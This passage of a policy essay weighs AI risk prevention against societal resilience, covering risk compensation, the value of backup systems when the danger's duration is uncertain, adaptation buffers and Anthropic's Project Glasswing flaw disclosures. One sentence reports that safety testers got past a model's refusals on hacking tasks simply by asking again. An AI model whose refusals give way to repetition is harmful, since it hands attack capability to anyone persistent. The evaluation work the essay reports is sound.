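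Nobody could test either theory, since no nuclear war happened with or without shelters. The CIA studied the Soviet programme, which was much larger than the American one, and judged in 1978 that it would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. Switzerland built shelter places for nearly everyone, but these seem unlikely to have provoked a war, because the Swiss had no nuclear weapons. Shelters are a worry when they protect the people who can start the disaster. Hospital generators are like the Swiss shelters, because the patients they protect are not the people who could start an AI disaster. A government that hardened its own networks and then felt freer to use AI hacking tools against a rival would be much closer to the superpowers.

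### Who pays when AI fails

AI developers could count other people's preparations when they decide whether a model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk acceptable. It also allows for the argument that a model is safe on balance, even if some people misuse it, because it makes society more robust. Better defences would lower the estimated risk by making attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful when they do.

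This is reasonable accounting, but it could build risk compensation into the rules. Suppose a developer promises to keep the expected harm from misuse below $100 million a year. If backup systems at hospitals and power companies halve the damage from each attack, the developer can allow twice as many attacks and still keep its promise. The public would have paid for the backups and be no safer. A limit on the number or probability of attacks would not have this flaw.

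Critics of the industry make a broader complaint about who bears its risks. SOAS Spirit's *How the AI Industry Speaks the Language of Public Interest*, an article in a London student newspaper, describes "risk socialisation in service of private return", in which workers, communities and taxpayers bear the risks while valuations protect investors. Its examples include pollution and water use by data centres. Resilience spending could fit this pattern if hospitals have to buy protection against products that other people profit from.

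The OpenAI Foundation has an obvious conflict of interest, because it owns a stake in the company whose models it is helping society to withstand. In an essay for the foundation, Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team believed AI would benefit society mainly if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment. Zaremba now calls this "only one part of the puzzle", which a critic could read as shifting the burden from AI developers to society.

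Zaremba replies in the same essay that alignment remains "critical", and the safety of models is one of the programme's four areas. Bernardi and colleagues likewise present adaptation as an addition to controlling AI capabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents resilience as a further layer for when technical safeguards fail. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues for a more resilient society, also says that handing a task to AI should not erase human or institutional responsibility, and that planners should ask where the harms fall. These replies seem sincere, but what advocates want is not evidence of how a developer under pressure from competitors will behave.

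The foundation can also stop dangerous releases. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, acknowledges in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the foundation kept approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. In a 2026 update, the group wrote that the foundation's safety committee "supposedly" has this power. The foundation's willingness to use it would be better evidence about its priorities than the size of its resilience grants.

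The sums are still small. The $130 million or so in resilience grants that the foundation was finalising in June is about 2 percent of what the CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies, so the public would still bear nearly all of the cost of a similar AI failure. Grants this small are also unlikely to have made any developer much bolder so far.

### Trusting prevention too much

Good prevention can also make people careless. In the Dutch levee effect, for example, better dikes drew more people onto land that could flood. If prevention halves the number of failures but each one does twice the harm, the total harm stays the same.

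The *Titanic* had 20 lifeboats when it sank in 1912, more than the law required, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard. About 1,500 people died. Alfred Chalmers, a former official of the British Board of Trade, told the inquiry that stronger ships with watertight compartments had made extra boats seem unnecessary. The compartments were a sensible improvement, but it was a mistake to treat them as a substitute for boats.

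TEPCO, which owned and ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, admitted in 2012 that it had feared planning for a severe accident would alarm the public and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. A company that sells AI agents to hospitals may likewise be reluctant to supply a plan for running the wards without them. Nearly all private AI safety grants go to prevention, so neglecting preparation seems a more immediate problem than complacency caused by resilience.

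### Does a longer danger make people more careless?

Time probably strengthens both effects, because habits and budgets change slowly. If people gradually take more risk as they get used to a protection, its benefit shrinks each year, just as it does when the equipment wears out. Let *c* be the share of the benefit lost to carelessness each year. The value of the protection is then

*B* / (*r* + *d* + *h* + *c*)

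When *c* is 5 percent, the slow-wearing generator's value falls from 4*B* to 3.3*B* if the danger has a 20 percent chance of ending each year, and from 20*B* to 10*B* if the danger never ends. The generator is still worth more when the danger lasts longer, but the ratio between these two cases drops from five to three.

No study has measured *c* for AI, and most of the other evidence covers short periods. The climate experiments recorded what people did minutes after reading a text, and the German survey lasted less than four years. In the bank records, which run longer, insured banks increased their lending fairly quickly, but depositors stopped paying attention to risk mainly from 1916, some years after most of the states had introduced insurance. This was during a boom, when few banks were failing. Frequent small failures might keep people alert, so a long danger with quiet decades is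 likely to cause more carelessness than one with regular small failures.

The same *c* applies to prevention, as the levee effect suggests. Carelessness is therefore a reason to expect less from any lasting protection. It favours prevention over resilience only where the people deciding how much risk to take are those whom resilience protects or whose losses it covers.

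## How should money be split when nobody knows how long the danger will last?

If a hospital manager can't tell whether attacks will fade in a few years or go on forever, the manager can work out what a generator is worth by averaging its value over the two possibilities. Suppose the manager gives a 70 percent chance that the danger ends at a rate of 20 percent a year and a 30 percent chance that it never ends. The slow-wearing generator from the earlier arithmetic is worth 4*B* in the first case and 20*B* in the second. Its value today is 0.7 × 4*B* + 0.3 × 20*B*, or 8.8*B*, and about two-thirds of that comes from the less likely case.

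Averaging the rates instead gives the wrong answer. A 70 percent chance of a 20 percent rate averages to 14 percent, which would make the generator worth only 5.3*B*. That calculation treats the danger as certain to end, after about seven years on average, so it leaves out the most important case, in which the danger never ends.

If the generator costs 6*B*, a manager who is sure the danger will end should not buy it, because it would be worth only 4*B*. If *p* is the probability that the danger never ends, the generator's expected value is 4*B* + 16*B* × *p*, which exceeds 6*B* once *p* passes 12.5 percent. A manager who thinks the attacks are 80 percent likely to fade puts *p* at 20 percent, and so should prefer buying the generator to never having one.

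The same beliefs matter much less for something that wears out at 30 percent a year. It is worth 1.9*B* if the danger ends at 20 percent a year, 3.0*B* if it never ends, and 2.2*B* to the undecided manager. The length of the danger changes the decision only if the price is between 1.9*B* and 3.0*B*, whereas the range for the generator is 4*B* to 20*B*. Funders can therefore skip the argument about duration for most short-lived purchases and save it for expensive things that last.

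### Buying now or waiting

The 12.5 percent threshold compares buying today with never buying. The manager can also wait and learn from whether the attacks continue. A danger that ends at a rate of 20 percent a year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting five years. If the attacks are still coming by then, a manager who initially put the chance of a lasting danger at 30 percent should now put it at 54 percent, which raises the generator's value to 12.6*B*.

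At a price of 6*B*, which is $3 million when *B* is $500,000, buying now gains the hospital $1.4 million on average. Waiting five years, and buying only if the attacks continue, gains about $1.6 million in today's money. The hospital goes unprotected for those five years, but there is a 44 percent chance that the danger will have ended and the hospital will keep its $3 million. At the $1 million price used earlier, waiting loses money whatever the manager believes, because the generator pays for itself in about two years. So waiting makes sense only for expensive purchases, and a hired team can cover the gap if it costs less than the losses it prevents.

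The hospital can wait because it would survive an attack in the meantime, but nobody can respond to a terminal failure after it happens. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth 16*v* if the risk drops after two centuries and 0.1*v* if it never does. With the same 70–30 odds, the average is 11.2*v*, nearly all from the case where the danger ends. The same odds therefore support buying generators mainly because the danger might last, and preventing extinction mainly because it might end. A funder who picked a single best guess about duration would undervalue one or the other.

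### Spending before the decisive years

A funder who saves money for a long danger may find that the years that mattered have already passed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the researchers behind the three-layer formula, had earlier worked out how much weight to give that possibility in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arriving in the 50 years after that. Because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 100. An extra researcher-year therefore helps more if AI comes soon, because the total will be small.

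His first model multiplies three ratios, each comparing the early case with the late one. He used the median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, people could judge what would be useful for it 1.5 times as well, and the late case would eventually receive ten times as much work. The product is 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the late case, despite being much less likely to matter.

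That model assumes that work done now attracts no further work. His second model assumes that every addition keeps growing along with the field, so only the work already done counts. The late case had received three times as much work, so work on the early case came out only 0.66 times as valuable as work on the late case (0.22 × 3). Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The inputs are weak, since only five people estimated the eventual difference in work, and their answers ran from 1.4 to 30. If the early and late cases were equally likely, which many people would now think more realistic, work on the early case would be 15 times as valuable under the first model and 3 times as valuable under the second.

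Cotton-Barratt wrote about when AI will arrive, not how long the danger will last, but the first years of a long danger resemble his case of early arrival. Few people have prepared for 2027, while insurers, regulators and richer governments will have had decades to prepare for 2045. A dollar that takes effect in 2027 therefore probably does more good than one that takes effect in 2045, even if both years are equally dangerous. This applies to emergency plans as well as safety research, but it matters most for preventing terminal failures, because money that arrives after one is useless.

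Spending everything at once is also a mistake if the effects fade. Suppose the danger lasts four decades, with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe in each, and a funder has $40 million. Every $10 million spent halves the risk. With no spending, the chance of catastrophe over the four decades is 28 percent.

| | Effects last for good | Effects fade after a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $40 million in the first decade | 2% | 23% |
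| Spend $10 million in each decade | 7% | 15% |

In the right-hand column, spending a fourth $10 million in the first decade lowers that decade's risk only from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Spending it in the second decade instead would lower that decade's risk from 8 percent to 4 percent. Money for protection that fades should therefore be spread across every period, while lasting protection should be bought as early as possible. Waiting lets the money earn interest, but a catastrophe could happen before anyone spends it.

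### Buying time

Another option is to put prevention first, to give resilience time to catch up. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from the fact that older models are getting cheaper to copy. Governments can track the few companies at the frontier, she argues, but they cannot keep a particular hacking skill from spreading for long.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the interval before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can see that criminals will soon have the ability. During this time, power companies can change their security practices, and governments can plan for recovery or stockpile protective equipment. Limits on access lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting preparation start earlier. Toner doubts that the buffer would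 be enough if several threats arrived within a few years, and she does not apply the idea to loss of control.

Withholding a model protects people only until someone else releases an equally capable one, but software repairs made in the meantime can last as long as the software does. The value of a delay therefore depends largely on how many repairs people finish before it ends.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much time there is before downloadable models match the hacking abilities of restricted ones. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the best restricted ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a restricted model from February on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks. DeepSeek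 V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate at the upper end of the institute's range.

The gap could be wider for an unusually strong model. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If downloadable models stayed on the old trend, they would reach its level between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after its restricted launch in April 2026. AISI warns that its own measurements can't be used to predict whether they will.

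### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, is the best test of the idea so far. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Fixing them was much slower. The company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures.

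On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), including power, water and healthcare organisations, and promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released a model of the same class to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifted for a small group of defenders.

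Defenders therefore had this level of ability to themselves for two months. The safeguards partly extended that lead, since criminals would have to get past them or wait for a model without them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

People dispute how much repair work defenders have done since. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records and only 217 marked as fixed, 15 of them since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, added that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had checked 34 of Glasswing's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

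The criticism is partly unfair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. He also points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. But even the higher figure is only about an eighth of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent to maintainers. At 629 fixes in seven months, the rest would take about four years, or perhaps half that if many of them turn out like curl's.

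Organisations with staff to fix their own code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. Volunteers were short of time to check and repair code, and most of the launch money went elsewhere. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*. Credits can also help with writing patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review them. The company also said at the launch that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", so it knew the buffer would be too short for the whole job.

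Hurried repairs can also cause failures. In six days in November, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic, two large banks and the National Security Agency's classified network. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, found that nobody responsible had called any of them an attack and that most happened while someone was changing or fixing something. Microsoft blamed a bug from a July update, and the government blamed a contractor's cable work for a halt to flights that led to more than 9,100 cancellations. Some of these changes had nothing to do with security flaws, so the outages are only suggestive. Still, a hospital that installs twice as many patches should expect more of them to go wrong, so more prevention of this kind increases the need for resilience, such as a way to return to the previous version.

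### Deciding without a forecast

Some purchases are good value however long the danger lasts, such as a generator priced below 4*B* and probably anything that also helps in ordinary power cuts or epidemics. These should come first, because nothing we later learn about the duration would make them a mistake.

The next priority is whatever takes longest to put in place. If new hospital software takes four years to install, a hospital that waits five years to learn more before starting will be unprotected for nine. It could instead pay now for the slow but less expensive steps, such as the design, the permits and a place in the supplier's queue, and decide on the rest later. If the design costs $300,000 of a $3 million project, the hospital risks a tenth of the money to avoid most of the delay. Training specialists and passing laws that let officials shut down networks are also slow, and the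 laws cost little.

For everything else, a funder can decide in advance what evidence would change the split, because forecasts go out of date too quickly to set a budget for several years. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models then exceeded that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

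A useful signal for a hospital is how quickly attackers exploit flaws compared with how quickly defenders patch them. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. The samples differ, but if both figures are roughly right, attackers are now faster than the typical organisation. A hospital that had promised to move money from patching to recovery when this happened would be moving it now. It could instead pay to patch faster, as long as it can still test the patches.

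The number of published flaws is a worse signal. It passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, but Lichtenberg cites a recount that found hardly any increase in flaws needing urgent patching. The trend over several years could still help show how long the danger will last. If AI is mainly working through a finite stock of old mistakes, discoveries will peak and decline, and this part of the danger is temporary. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, note that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, already sees signs of a peak. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise to take a long time to level off. A funder could treat two years of falling discoveries in old code as a reason to buy fewer lasting defences.

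### Learning from incidents

People also learn about the hazard rate from incidents. *Mitigating Disaster Risks to Sustain Growth* (Hong, Wang and Yang, 2020) models a country that doesn't know whether disasters strike at a high rate or a low one. People become suddenly more pessimistic after each disaster and a little more hopeful with each quiet year, and they adjust their spending on preparation, such as ventilator stockpiles, to match. A disaster does more damage after a long quiet period because people have prepared less.

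Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health ministry thinks the yearly chance of a large attack is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent. One attack would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 83 percent, because an attack is five times as likely under that rate. Five years without an attack would instead lower it from 50 to 40 percent, and it would take about 20 quiet years to cancel the effect of a single attack. Budgets should therefore rise sharply after a disaster and then fall slowly. California stopped maintaining its mobile hospitals after five quiet years, but on these numbers five quiet years would justify only a modest cut.

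Hong and colleagues assume that the true rate never changes, but for AI it probably does. Five quiet years with one generation of AI models are weak evidence about the next generation, so an AI budget should fall even more slowly than their analysis implies.

### What different funders should do

Philanthropists have the strongest reason to spend early and on prevention. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation both expect to give far more in the coming years, so a dollar given now is a larger share of the money that will reach the first dangerous years. Philanthropists can also fund slow work that nobody else will pay for, such as training specialists or measuring how well safety methods carry over to new models. They are poorly suited to owning generators, which need 25 years of upkeep. The Glasswing experience suggests a cheap exception, paying open-source maintainers for the hours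 they spend on repairs.

Governments should buy most of the lasting resilience, because they can borrow cheaply, will still exist in 30 years, and gain whenever a generator helps in a storm. They also need to because the private sector will buy too little. In Hong and colleagues' model, firms spend nothing on preparation because the benefit of a less fragile economy is spread over everyone. The government corrects this by taxing capital and refunding what firms spend on preparation. Zero is too pessimistic, since hospitals buy generators to protect themselves, but a hospital gains little from making its neighbours safer. A government also needs a rule that keeps the budget up in quiet years, for example that a minister can't empty the resilience fund without a vote in parliament.

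An AI developer decides when the buffer starts and has some control over how long it lasts. Only the developer can delay the release or build the safeguards, so it should spend its own money mainly on prevention. But a developer acting alone gains only the months until a rival catches up, and should use them for repairs that will outlast its lead. It could set a date for wider release and move it depending on how many serious flaws defenders have fixed, rather than how many they have found. At the last count before Anthropic's June release, maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious open-source flaws reported to them.
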